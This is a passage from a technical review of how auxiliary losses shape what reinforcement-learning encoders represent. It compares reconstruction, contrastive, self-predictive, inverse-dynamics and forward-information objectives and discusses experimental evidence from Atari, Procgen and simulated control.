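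They also gave a small version of the maze to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a written navigation task. In all six formats they tried, the model's internal activations were similar for places with the same best action. Activations for symmetric places were clearly more similar than those for places at the same depth only when the maze was drawn as a tree in the prompt. The model could therefore show either pattern depending on the wording, without any change to its weights. The experiment did not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how a policy loss affects a language model.

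### Should the actor and critic share an encoder?

Raileanu and Fergus agree with Garcin et al. that predicting value can require details of a level that a policy should ignore. The evidence conflicts on whether separate encoders are enough to fix this.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, called sharing features "critical" on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus agreed that simply separating the networks fails, because the policy loss is too noisy to train an image encoder well by itself. Yet Garcin and colleagues' separate PPO networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. The training schedule may explain the difference. Cobbe and colleagues found that one pass over the data was nearly always enough for the policy, while value learning benefited from more, and Garcin and colleagues used a similar schedule for their separate networks.

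Cobbe and colleagues' PPG trains separate policy and value networks most of the time, but at intervals it also trains the policy network to predict value, with a penalty for changing that network's action probabilities. The policy network therefore learns features useful for predicting value without constant interference from the value loss.

In Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, PPG scored higher than DAAC on the training levels (145 against 131) but lower on new levels (152 against 162). Value features therefore helped the actor overall, but advantage features generalised better.

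Garcin and colleagues found that PPG's value training improved performance only when it used large, varied batches of data. They suggest that such batches teach the actor patterns of value that hold across levels, whereas small batches favour details of particular levels. This could explain how PPG helps despite the danger of memorising levels.

In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) kept a shared encoder on Procgen but gave the critic a separate output head for each training level. This raised average scores on unseen levels by 40.8%. In BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task with separate actor and critic networks, the same change to the critic raised the average return on new terrain from 91 to 190. When they also gave the actor the terrain's identity, performance collapsed, even on the training terrains.

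In Liu and colleagues' explanation, a critic that cannot tell an easy level from a hard one misestimates the advantage, because it predicts a value between theirs. Poor actions in the easy level then look better than expected, and good actions in the hard level look worse. Knowing the level can therefore help the critic guide the policy, even though the policy itself should not depend on the level. Separate heads may also reduce the need for the encoder to identify the level.

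The Atari transfer and Procgen studies tested different things, which may explain why value-trained features did better in one and worse in the other. DQN uses its features to predict a value for every action, while PPO's critic predicts only one value per state. Halvagal and colleagues also moved agents between games and replaced the heads, whereas the Procgen tests used new levels of the same game.

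The distinction between action values and state values may also explain why some designs train shared layers with the critic's loss and others block it. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), only the critic's loss trains the shared image layers. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) uses a similar design for an agent with memory, on the grounds that its critics must learn values for all actions while the actor needs only the best one. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, whose critic predicts state values, blocks the critic's loss because letting it train the policy's encoder can destabilise learning.

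## How do self-supervised losses add information that reward leaves out?

Value and policy losses give an encoder no reason to represent a vase that never affects reward. A self-supervised auxiliary loss can supply one, because its error reaches the encoder by a separate route. If $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the value or policy loss and the auxiliary loss has weight $\eta$, the gradient for the encoder's weights becomes

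$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}} = \left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{RL}}}{\partial \phi} + \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial \phi}\right)\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}}$$

The second term does not depend on reward, so it can build up a feature even where the first term is zero. The features it builds up depend on what the loss predicts. Echchahed and Castro survey four common choices: reconstructing the observation, picking out a related observation from unrelated ones, predicting the next feature vector, and inferring the action taken.

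### Redrawing the image

A reconstruction loss trains a second network, the decoder $D$, to redraw the observation from the features:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|D(\phi(o)) - o\right\|^2\right]$$

The error at each pixel passes back through the decoder into the encoder. A perfect reconstruction requires features that encode everything visible in the image, including the vase, the lamp and the colour of the walls. But an encoder usually has far fewer features than the image has pixels, so it has to leave some details out, and the squared error determines which ones.

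An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, so a four-pixel ball covers less than 0.1% of it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ball is white on a black background, leaving the ball out of a reconstruction adds 4 to the total squared error. Getting every pixel wrong by 0.1 adds about 71. A slightly wrong background therefore adds about 18 times as much error as a missing ball, even in a game like Pong, where the ball decides every point.

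The problem also arises when observations are short lists of numbers instead of images. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* that the numbers with the largest ranges tend to dominate the reconstruction error. They describe a recent method that rescales all the numbers first.

A busy background makes this problem worse. *VJEPA* (2026) predicts that a linear autoencoder will encode whatever varies most, so a strongly varying distraction will displace a weaker signal. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) makes a similar point about image-based agents and proposes reconstructing only the task-relevant parts of the image, which someone must identify.

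*Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested DreamerV3, an agent whose world model learns partly by reconstructing images, on complex but predictable backgrounds. The reconstructions showed the agent's body less clearly or replaced it with background, especially where the outcome of a movement was uncertain. Unpredictable backgrounds caused less trouble, presumably because the model could not reduce its error by learning them.

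Reconstruction itself may not always be to blame. In a linear test with 20 observed numbers and four features, *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) found that a probe recovered the hidden state considerably better after latent prediction replaced reconstruction. The paper suggests that reconstruction had used features to encode noise. Yet principal component analysis, which like reconstruction keeps the directions of greatest variance, separated signal from noise very well on the same data.

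A close relative of reconstruction predicts the next observation from the current features and the action:

$$L_{\text{next}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|D(\phi(o), a) - o'\right\|^2\right]$$

Next-observation prediction has the same bias towards large areas of the image, but it does not require features for things that don't persist. Suppose a lamp switches on or off at random at every step. Reconstruction requires the features to encode the lamp's current setting, but next-observation prediction does not, because the current setting gives no information about the next one. Both losses require the features to encode the vase's condition, which carries over to the next image.

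### Picking out the right screen

Contrastive losses avoid drawing anything. The network receives one observation $o$, a related observation $o^+$ and several unrelated ones $o_i^-$, and it has to pick out the related one. In many agents $o^+$ is simply the next screen. The most widely used version, InfoNCE, is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(o,\,o^+)}}{e^{f(o,\,o^+)} + \sum_i e^{f(o,\,o_i^-)}}\right], \qquad f(o, o') = \phi(o)^\top W \phi(o')$$

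where $f$ scores how well two observations match and $W$ is a learned matrix. The fraction is the probability $p$ that the network assigns to the right answer. The gradient reaches the encoder through all the observations at once. It makes the features of the true pair match better and those of the false pairs match worse. A small object can matter as much as a large one, provided that it helps to identify the right screen.

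However, one easy feature may be enough to identify the true pair. Suppose there are 64 candidates and the screen includes a clock. At first the network can only guess, so it gives the true pair a probability of $p = 1/64$. The gradient on the true pair's score is proportional to $1 - p$, which is about 0.98. Once the encoder has learned to read the clock, $p$ might rise to 0.99 and $1 - p$ would fall to 0.01, leaving very little training signal for anything else on the screen.

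The choice of candidates also affects what the encoder learns. If all of them come from the same run through the corridor, the walls have the same colour in every image, so colour cannot help identify the right one. If they come from many runs, colour rules out about half of them.

Some contrastive methods pair each observation with an altered copy, such as a cropped or recoloured one. The encoder learns to match the two, and so to ignore whatever the alteration changes. With random colour changes, it would learn to treat red and blue walls alike. This helps if colour never matters to the task, but the designer has to know that in advance.

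### What the encoders kept in Atari games

Anand and colleagues could read less information with probes from reward-trained agents than from untrained networks, but they mainly wanted to compare self-supervised encoders. They trained each encoder without reward on screens from random play in 22 Atari games, then froze it and trained linear probes to read facts about the game from its output. Each encoder turned a single screen into 256 features.

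"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" tests two encoders trained to generate pixels and two contrastive encoders. The first pixel encoder is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which reconstructs the screen from a slightly noisy code and is penalized for codes that stray from a standard distribution. The second predicts the next screen. The contrastive encoders are contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which uses a summary of past screens to pick out later ones, and the paper's own method, Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM), which compares small patches of the screen.

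The table gives the mean F1 score for each kind of fact. The last column is for a network trained directly on the correct answers.

| Kind of fact | Untrained | VAE | Next screen | CPC | ST-DIM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
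| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects such as balls and missiles were hardest for every method. The VAE did no better on them than an untrained network, as expected from how few pixels they occupy. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the VAE's features scored 0.01 overall, the same as guessing, while an untrained network scored 0.50. A self-supervised loss can therefore make information harder to extract from the features, just as a value loss can.

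A self-supervised loss can capture an easy feature and neglect others, as happened in Boxing, where the screen includes a clock. CPC's features predicted the clock time with a score of 0.79 but the player's horizontal position with only 0.19. Next-screen prediction scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.54 for the player. The clock covers few pixels but has many possible values, whereas the boxers are large. Anand and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses tend to capture facts with many possible values, while pixel losses tend to capture large objects, and they suggest combining the two.

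ST-DIM did well on both, scoring 0.92 for the clock and 0.56 for the player's horizontal position. It gives each patch its own test. For the patch at position $(m,n)$, one of its two losses uses the score

$$f_{m,n}(o_t, o_{t+1}) = \phi_{m,n}(o_t)^\top W \phi_{m,n}(o_{t+1})$$

to match the patch with the same patch one step later. The other loss matches the features of the whole screen with each patch of the next screen. Each patch covers about a sixteenth of the screen, so a clock in one place cannot identify the contents of a patch elsewhere.

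Tests that removed parts of the method support this explanation. A version that compared only whole screens scored 0.81 for the clock but 0.13 for the player's horizontal position. Across all games, it averaged 0.37 for small objects, compared with 0.51 for the full method. Comparing successive moments also mattered, since a version without any such comparison averaged 0.26 over all facts, well below the 0.44 of an untrained network.

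Anand and colleagues repeated the test on screens from trained PPO agents, which allows a direct comparison with features learned from reward. The PPO agents' own features had a mean score of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for both the VAE and an untrained network, 0.54 for next-screen prediction, 0.56 for CPC and 0.62 for ST-DIM. In Pong, PPO scored 0.09 and ST-DIM scored 0.79. The self-supervised encoders learned from their self-supervised losses alone, so the results don't show how much of the added information would remain if a value loss also trained them.

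### Predicting the next features

Latent self-prediction replaces the next image with the next feature vector. A predictor $g$ receives the current features and the action:

$$L_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|g(\phi(o), a) - \phi(o')\right\|^2\right]$$

With self-prediction, the encoder no longer has to account for every pixel, but it can reach zero loss by giving every observation the same vector. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with value learning, which at least has to match the actual reward, and describes the self-prediction error as "apparently not grounded in concrete quantities in the environment".

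In practice, most agents put a stop-gradient on the target:

$$L_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|g(\phi(o), a) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\phi(o')\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

The error then reaches the encoder only through the predictor and the current observation. Many agents also compute the target with a *target network*, a copy of the encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$ follow the current weights $\theta$ slowly:

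$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the current encoder.

A stop-gradient helps by changing the path that training takes, even though a constant vector still gives zero loss. Suppose one feature is +1 when a door in the corridor is open and −1 when it is closed, and the door changes with probability 0.05 at each step. The best prediction of the next value is 0.9 times the current one, which leaves an average squared error of 0.19. Without a stop-gradient, the encoder can reduce this error by shrinking the feature. The error falls to about 0.05 if the feature's values are ±0.5, and to zero if the feature is always 0.

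With a stop-gradient, the target stays at ±1 during the update. Shrinking the feature for the current observation to ±0.5 would change the prediction to ±0.45 and raise the error to 0.39. The factor of 0.9 already minimizes the error, so the gradient on the feature's size is zero and its size doesn't change.

This balance depends on a good predictor. If the predictor multiplied by 1 instead of 0.9, its predictions would be too large, so training would shrink the feature. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that with a stop-gradient and a predictor that is always the best possible one for the current features, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant and the features cannot collapse. Tang and Munos later proved the same for TD learning.

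In small random environments, two initially unrelated features became increasingly alike when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Ni and colleagues extended the proof to predictors that use the action, agents that see only part of the state, and target networks, though only for linear models without a reinforcement learning loss.

The theory describes deep networks only roughly. Ni and colleagues trained agents with 50 features to control simulated bodies. Without a stop-gradient, the rank of the features fell sharply from an initial 50, and it fell furthest in the tasks with the longest observations. A stop-gradient made the decline smaller. On 20 grid-world tasks, a plain stop-gradient also reduced the decline, but only a slow target network prevented it.

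### What survives without collapse

Tang and colleagues also work out which features self-prediction favours in an idealised case where transition probabilities are symmetric, all states are equally common and the features start out unrelated. Training then increases a quantity that is largest when the features match the patterns whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values. Slow-changing properties have the advantage, as they do under TD learning. An encoder with too few features to represent wall colour, the door and a randomly switching lamp would tend to lose the lamp first.

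Self-prediction can therefore preserve wall colour without help from reward. But the loss does not require this, because an encoder that ignores colour can also reach zero loss. Whether the encoder keeps colour depends on the initial features and the course of training. Even in the idealised case, training can stop before it reaches the best patterns, as Tang and colleagues show in an example with two states and one feature.

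The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is also not very informative. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *R2R2* that every transition matrix has a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 that takes the same value in all states. A feature that matches this pattern cannot distinguish between any two states. Song and colleagues still argue for keeping it because they regard it as part of the global dynamics.

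Their method also uses a more direct guard against collapse. It adds a penalty when a feature varies too little over a batch of data:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\left(0,\; v - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}\right)$$

Here $z_j$ is the $j$-th of $d$ features and $v$ is the smallest acceptable standard deviation. A second penalty discourages redundant features. Song and colleagues use these penalties because self-predictive features degrade when an agent trains many times on the same data.

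In their standard form, such penalties force an encoder to make more distinctions. An encoder that separates only the four cells of the corridor can have at most three features that vary and are uncorrelated with one another. Producing ten such features would require the encoder to output at least 11 different vectors. But the penalties do not specify what the extra vectors should represent, so these vectors could encode the vase, the lamp or flicker in the camera image.

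For one of their agents, Song and colleagues also pass the original observation to the actor and critic alongside the learned features, to preserve detail that the encoder might lose. The actor and critic can then use this detail, but they still learn from reward whether to do so.

### Why predicting reward does not bring in the vase

Adding reward prediction rules out a constant encoder, but the learned features can still leave out the vase. In the corridor where mending carries a fixed penalty, an encoder with one vector per cell already predicts the reward and its own next features perfectly, any number of steps ahead. Neither the reward loss nor the feature-prediction loss then has a gradient that would add the vase, and a more powerful predictor would not change that. The vase's condition affects only the image, and this training never compares the features with the image.

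### Inferring the action

An inverse-dynamics loss trains a head to infer which action led from one observation to the next:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p\big(a \mid \phi(o), \phi(o')\big)\right]$$

The gradient reaches the encoder through both observations. The features have to keep whatever reveals the action, usually the parts of the scene that the agent can change.

In the vase corridor, suppose the robot chooses between "go" and "go and mend" at random. Both actions move it forward one cell, so its position gives no clue to which it chose. But if the vase was broken beforehand, it will be intact after "go and mend" and still broken after "go". The action-prediction loss therefore requires the encoder to represent the vase's condition, which reward ignores, but not the robot's cell, on which the value depends. Training the same encoder to predict action values as well would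 make it distinguish the four cells, giving eight classes. It could still leave out the lamp, which neither action changes.

The features that an inverse dynamics loss requires also depend on how the agent behaves. Once a robot trained on reward chooses "go" every time, the head can predict the action without using either image, so the loss no longer requires any features. The loss is most informative while the agent still tries different actions in the same situation.

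Some self-supervised losses are meant to leave out things the agent cannot control. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) studies a related kind of model, which compresses the change between two observations into a short code. In a linear version, adding action prediction made the code capture more of the changes the agent had caused and less of the outside noise. The proof assumes that the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions, and it does not guarantee that the code will keep outside events that matter, such as a traffic light turning red.

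### Which objectives are sufficient for control?

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined whether such omissions could prevent an agent from learning the best policy. They call an objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it can express the optimal action values, whatever the reward. They express three families of losses as amounts of mutual information between the features $Z_t$, the action $A_t$ and later features:

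$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), \qquad J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), \qquad J_{\text{inv}} = I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$$

The analysis assumes that the observation contains the full state, reward depends only on the state, the data cover every state, and training finds the objective's true maximum. An objective that fails under these conditions can't be relied on in harder ones.

Only forward information, $J_{\text{fwd}}$, is sufficient for every reward function. It differs from plain self-prediction in an important way, which is clearer when it is written as

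$$J_{\text{fwd}} = H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. Self-prediction reduces only the second term, the uncertainty that remains after the prediction. The first term measures how varied the features are. A constant encoder makes both terms zero, so it scores nothing. To maximise the difference, the features must vary from state to state and must also be predictable. Because the result holds for any reward, it covers one that pays for an intact vase, so the features must include the vase.

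The drawback is that the features also keep everything else that is predictable. A self-driving car would have to represent buildings and trees along the road, though it could discard random noise that changes at every step. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no general representation can contain less than this and still be sufficient for any policy, but they leave the question open.

Inverse information is not sufficient for control. In *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, an article based on the paper, Rakelly (2022) gives the counterexample of a car that can stop or go at a traffic light. The reward depends on whether the action was right for the colour of the light. Suppose the encoder merges the two initial states, red and green, but keeps the later states separate. The later state still shows whether the car stopped or went,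 so the objective is at its maximum, but the encoded initial state doesn't show which action is right.

Adding immediate reward prediction does not solve the problem. The car has not yet done anything right or wrong in the two initial states, so they have the same reward, and an encoder can merge them and still predict that reward. In the example, planning on the merged states earned half the best possible return. Forward information would separate the two states, since "go" leads to different outcomes under red and green.

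State-only information leaves out the action, so maximizing it allows an encoder to merge states that need different actions. Suppose a left turn at one junction and a right turn at another lead to the same place, and the opposite turns lead to a second shared place. If a car has been turning at random, it is equally likely to reach either place from both junctions. The encoder can therefore merge the junctions, even though the best turn differs. Planning on the merged states again earned half the best return.

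Rakelly places Anand and colleagues' method in this family, along with CPC. The encoder that kept the most information in the Atari comparison is therefore not guaranteed to keep everything an agent needs. The probes measured what it learned from particular games, while the proof concerns the least it could learn and still maximise its objective.

### The missing fruit and the missing gripper

Rakelly and colleagues tested these predictions in a simple video game where a paddle moves left and right to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and measured how well a decoder could recover the positions of objects.

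The inverse-dynamics features did not capture the fruit's position precisely, because the paddle's movement is enough to reveal the action and the agent has no control over the fruit. In a second version, the agent had to open a gripper to catch the fruit, and a single action set whether the gripper would be open next, regardless of whether it was open already. State-only features then predicted the gripper's condition at about chance level. Features trained with forward information captured both the fruit's position and the gripper's condition. Agents performed worse with the incomplete features.

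The team then filled the background with ten coloured circles that changed randomly at every step. Inverse-dynamics features now failed in both versions of the game. An encoder that does not have to represent the fruit may use its features for the background instead.

The team designed these experiments to expose the weaknesses. Rakelly explains that they also penalised the total information in the features, to select the most compressed representation that still maximised each objective. Without this penalty, an encoder might keep information about the fruit by accident, as an untrained network does with wall colour. The team also trained each encoder without any reward. If inverse dynamics were used as an auxiliary loss, a value loss alongside it could make the encoder keep information about the fruit, because catching it earns reward. The value loss would not help with an uncontrollable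 object that has no effect on reward during training.

### Where the target comes from

The self-supervised losses that can make an encoder represent an object that reward leaves out have targets the encoder cannot change. In reconstruction and next-observation prediction, the target is the image itself. In contrastive learning, the targets pass through the encoder, but the data determine which candidate observation is correct. If the encoder gives the correct candidate and a wrong one the same vector, it cannot tell them apart, and the loss rises. These losses improve grounding because they penalize the encoder for failing to distinguish observations that differ, even when those observations have the same value.

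In latent self-prediction, the encoder helps produce its own target. A stop-gradient keeps the target fixed during each update but does not tie it to anything outside the network. If both the prediction and the target leave out an object, such as a vase, the loss does not penalize the omission. Adding reward ties the features to the environment, but only to the parts that affect reward. Inverse dynamics has a target from outside the network, the action, but it trains the encoder to keep only information that helps identify that action.

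Liu and colleagues train an agent to predict both the next image, which ties its features to the observations, and its own features five steps ahead, which makes them consistent over time. Simply adding the losses together did not reliably improve performance. They suspect that self-prediction constrained the shared features too tightly, so they added small linear layers to transform the features before applying the self-prediction loss.

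An observation-based target cannot supply information that the camera never captures. It may also give a visible detail so little weight that the encoder drops it, as the VAE did with small objects in the Atari games.

| Loss | Source of the target | What it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Current image | Anything that covers many pixels, including background | Small objects |
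| Next-observation prediction | Next image | Large things that persist or change predictably | Small objects; noise that does not persist |
| Contrastive learning on whole screens | The right observation among several | Facts that easily identify the right one | Facts made unnecessary by an easier one; anything that alterations change |
| Contrastive learning on patches | The right patch among several | Small objects as well as clocks and scores | Facts whose effect depends on the action |
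| Latent self-prediction alone | The encoder's own features | Nothing by requirement; slow-changing properties in idealised training | Potentially everything |
| Latent self-prediction with reward | The encoder's own features and the reward | Whatever affects reward now or later | The vase, the lamp and anything else reward ignores |
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken | What the agent's varied actions change | Fruit, traffic lights and other things outside its control |
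| Forward information | The next state, given the current state and action | Everything predictable, relevant or not | Random noise |

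## Do self-supervised losses make agents better, and for what reason?

In the corridor with the vase and the lamp, adding the vase's condition to the features cannot raise the robot's best possible score. Yet many agents score higher when researchers add a self-supervised loss, so the gain must come from something other than representing such facts.

Self-supervised losses may make agents better for three main reasons. They could help the encoder capture reward-relevant information that it would not have learned from the value or policy loss in the time available. They could also make optimisation easier by giving the network more frequent or steadier errors to learn from. Finally, they could prevent collapse by keeping the representations of different observations distinct while reward is rare, as InFeR does with random targets.

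These explanations overlap, since an encoder that learns faster will also contain more information at any given point in training. But they predict different results. If information is the cause, probes of the encoder should recover useful facts that training on reward alone leaves out. If optimisation is the cause, changes that add no facts about the environment should bring similar gains. If the losses work by preventing collapse, they should help most where reward is scarce, and the effect should be measurable in the rank of the features.

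### Early gains

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) added three losses to A3C to make an agent called UNREAL. The *pixel control* loss divided the middle of the screen into a 20 by 20 grid and trained extra outputs to find the actions that would change each cell most. *Reward prediction* used three successive screens to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, and half of its examples were rewarding moments. *Value replay* trained the critic again on recent experience.

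On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C. On average it needed only a tenth as many steps to reach A3C's best score, and it was less sensitive to the learning rate. Pixel control, reward prediction and value replay each helped. The last two have no target except reward, so their gains cannot come from learning information unrelated to reward, and they fit the optimisation explanation best. Jaderberg and colleagues did not probe the features, so pixel control could have worked in more than one way.

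They also tried reconstruction on three maze levels. It sped up early learning but left the final scores below those of plain A3C, perhaps because much of the encoder's capacity went to irrelevant parts of the image. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. Training the features to capture more of the image evidently does not guarantee a better agent.

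The evidence for the information explanation is stronger in simulated robotics. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) first measured how much worse SAC performed when it learned from images. On a walking task with a maximum score of 1,000, SAC scored 974 when given the body's positions and speeds directly, but only 33 when given images. On a running task, the scores were 836 and 366.

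Training a variational autoencoder jointly with SAC was unstable. The version that worked, SAC+AE, used an autoencoder without random noise and kept the actor's gradients from updating the image layers. It matched the leading world-model agents of the time on six tasks.

Yarats and colleagues froze the encoders from the running task and fitted a linear map from the features to the body's positions and speeds. The map's predictions were accurate for SAC+AE and much less accurate for SAC trained on images alone. An encoder trained on walking also helped new agents learn to stand and run, even though they had no reconstruction loss.

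These tests support the information explanation, but reward already depended on the added facts. For example, a robot cannot run well without some estimate of how its legs are moving. The comparison agent also performed badly, so its features are a poor guide to what a successful agent learns from reward alone.

Contrastive learning and self-prediction became prominent in 2020. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) cropped each stack of screens twice at random and trained the encoder to match the two crops. After 100,000 steps on 16 simulated control tasks, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a world-model agent. It nearly matched SAC agents that received the body's state directly. It also beat an efficient version of Rainbow on 19 of 26 Atari games. Schwarzer and colleagues' SPR (self-predictive representations) instead learned a model that predicts the agent's own later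 features.

In the control tasks, CURL also used the cropped images when learning from reward, so the comparison with earlier agents tested the extra loss and the cropping together.

### What cropping does by itself

Suppose a robot's stored experience contains one image taken two steps from the dock, where the correct value is 0.9. A network can learn this value from an accidental detail of that image. If the training procedure shifts the image by a few pixels each time, the network receives many slightly different images with the same target. The ordinary value loss then penalises any prediction that depends on exact pixel placement.

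DrQ trains on altered copies of each image and also averages the values predicted for two of them. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, averaging halves their variance, which gives the network a steadier target.

This kind of *image augmentation* adds only the designer's assumption that a small shift does not change the value of any action. It gives the encoder no new target. If anything, the features lose information, because training discourages them from encoding the picture's exact position in the frame. Any gain from augmentation therefore comes from better optimisation, in a broad sense that includes less memorising of stored images.

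In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested how much self-supervised losses help agents that already use augmentation. They trained SAC on six simulated control tasks for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per task. The losses included contrastive matching, reconstruction, and predicting how far an image had been rotated, actions, rewards or later features.

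No single self-supervised loss or hand-chosen combination of losses beat DrQ or the simpler RAD, both of which use augmentation alone. Of the 19 approaches with a self-supervised loss, 11 did not improve even on a more basic cropping baseline. A few did worse than SAC without augmentation, so an ill-suited loss can cancel the benefit of cropping.

The team then used an evolutionary search to choose the weights of several losses and the strength of the augmentation, training several agents to score each candidate setting. A search on the running task found combinations that also did well on other tasks and were better overall than any individual loss, but did worse than DrQ. A search across all six tasks produced an agent slightly better than RAD but still worse than DrQ.

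The results changed with the environment:

- On seven Atari games, training on cropped images made an efficient version of Rainbow worse. Reconstruction was the only addition that clearly improved it.
- On a real robot arm learning to reach a target, SAC failed without augmentation. With simple cropping it beat CURL, DrQ and a combination of losses from the search.

Li and colleagues conclude that no loss or augmentation works best on every task. They also found that scores rose and then fell as they cropped images more heavily, so a badly chosen crop in the baseline can make a self-supervised loss look more useful than it is. Their experiments were short, and other ways of combining the losses might work better. Still, much of CURL's advantage on the control tasks probably came from cropping.

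### Filtering out noise

Augmentation is less obviously useful when the observation is a list of numbers, some of them irrelevant. One approach to this problem trains the encoder on a *behavioural metric*, a measure of how differently two states behave. A typical metric is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = c_R\,|r_1 - r_2| + c_T\, d_T\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2)\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards that follow observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $P(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probabilities of what comes next. The function $d_T$ measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights. The metric loss trains the encoder so that distances between feature vectors match $d$. It uses reward, so it is not strictly self-supervised, but researchers often combine it with latent self-prediction.

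Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP, which adds losses for predicting the reward and the next features. They covered 370 combinations of task and noise. For six of the tasks, whose observations are lists of numbers, they also tested the effect of layer normalisation on the features. The table gives average scores over those six tasks for four of the agents.

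| Agent | Losses added to SAC | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | Metric | 411 | 516 |
| DeepMDP | Reward and self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | Metric and self-prediction | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP did worse than plain SAC until layer normalisation was added, and then did far better. Layer normalisation adds no information about the environment, which suggests that the difference comes from optimisation. SimSR already rescales its feature vectors to a fixed length, which may be why layer normalisation didn't improve it further. MICo's metric loss brought no improvement over SAC with or without layer normalisation. Removing self-prediction from a simplified SimSR lowered its scores, which suggests that self-prediction accounts for much of SimSR's success.

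Luo and colleagues also measured the features directly. Their *denoising factor* compares two average distances. $\mathrm{Pos}$ is the distance between feature vectors for the same underlying state with different noise, and $\mathrm{Neg}$ is the distance between vectors for randomly chosen observations:

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

If noise moves a vector by 1 on average and random observations are 3 apart, the factor is 0.5. It reaches 1 when noise has no effect on the features.

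One experiment isolated the metric loss by training a second encoder on it alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. That encoder filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained on self-prediction. Combining the two losses generally did not improve on self-prediction alone. Self-prediction did change what the features contained in this experiment, but the benefit came from leaving out random noise.

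An agent can also learn to ignore irrelevant inputs from reward alone. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, multiplied each input by a learned weight between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \sigma(\alpha_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th input, $\alpha_i$ is a number learned from the actor's or the critic's loss, and $\sigma$ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. The experiments used 12 control tasks with 40 irrelevant inputs added. Half of these inputs were random noise, and half depended on the agent's actions without affecting the task. The extra inputs lowered the scores of SAC, TD3 (another actor-critic method) and PPO. The learned weights brought the scores back towards those of agents that received only the relevant inputs.

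Senapati and Hanna also proved that irrelevant inputs slow down gradient descent in linear regression even when the gradient is averaged over unlimited data. In that case the slowdown comes from a harder optimisation problem rather than a lack of information, and the weights make that problem easier.

Their method works only if the same inputs are irrelevant at every step. That suits a list of sensor readings but not a camera image, where an object can appear at any pixel. Training one set of weights on the actor's and critic's losses together also failed almost completely, which fits the earlier evidence that the two losses favour different features.

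### Learning features from rewards and dynamics

Self-prediction is also central to MR.Q, the agent from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its encoder learns by predicting rewards, next features and episode ends, while the value and policy losses train only the networks that use those features. With one set of hyperparameters, the agent performed well across 118 environments, including Atari games and the control of simulated bodies.

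The design rests on a link between these predictions and value. Suppose the reward, the next features and the value are all linear functions of the current features. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proves that the resulting value estimate $\hat{Q}$ satisfies

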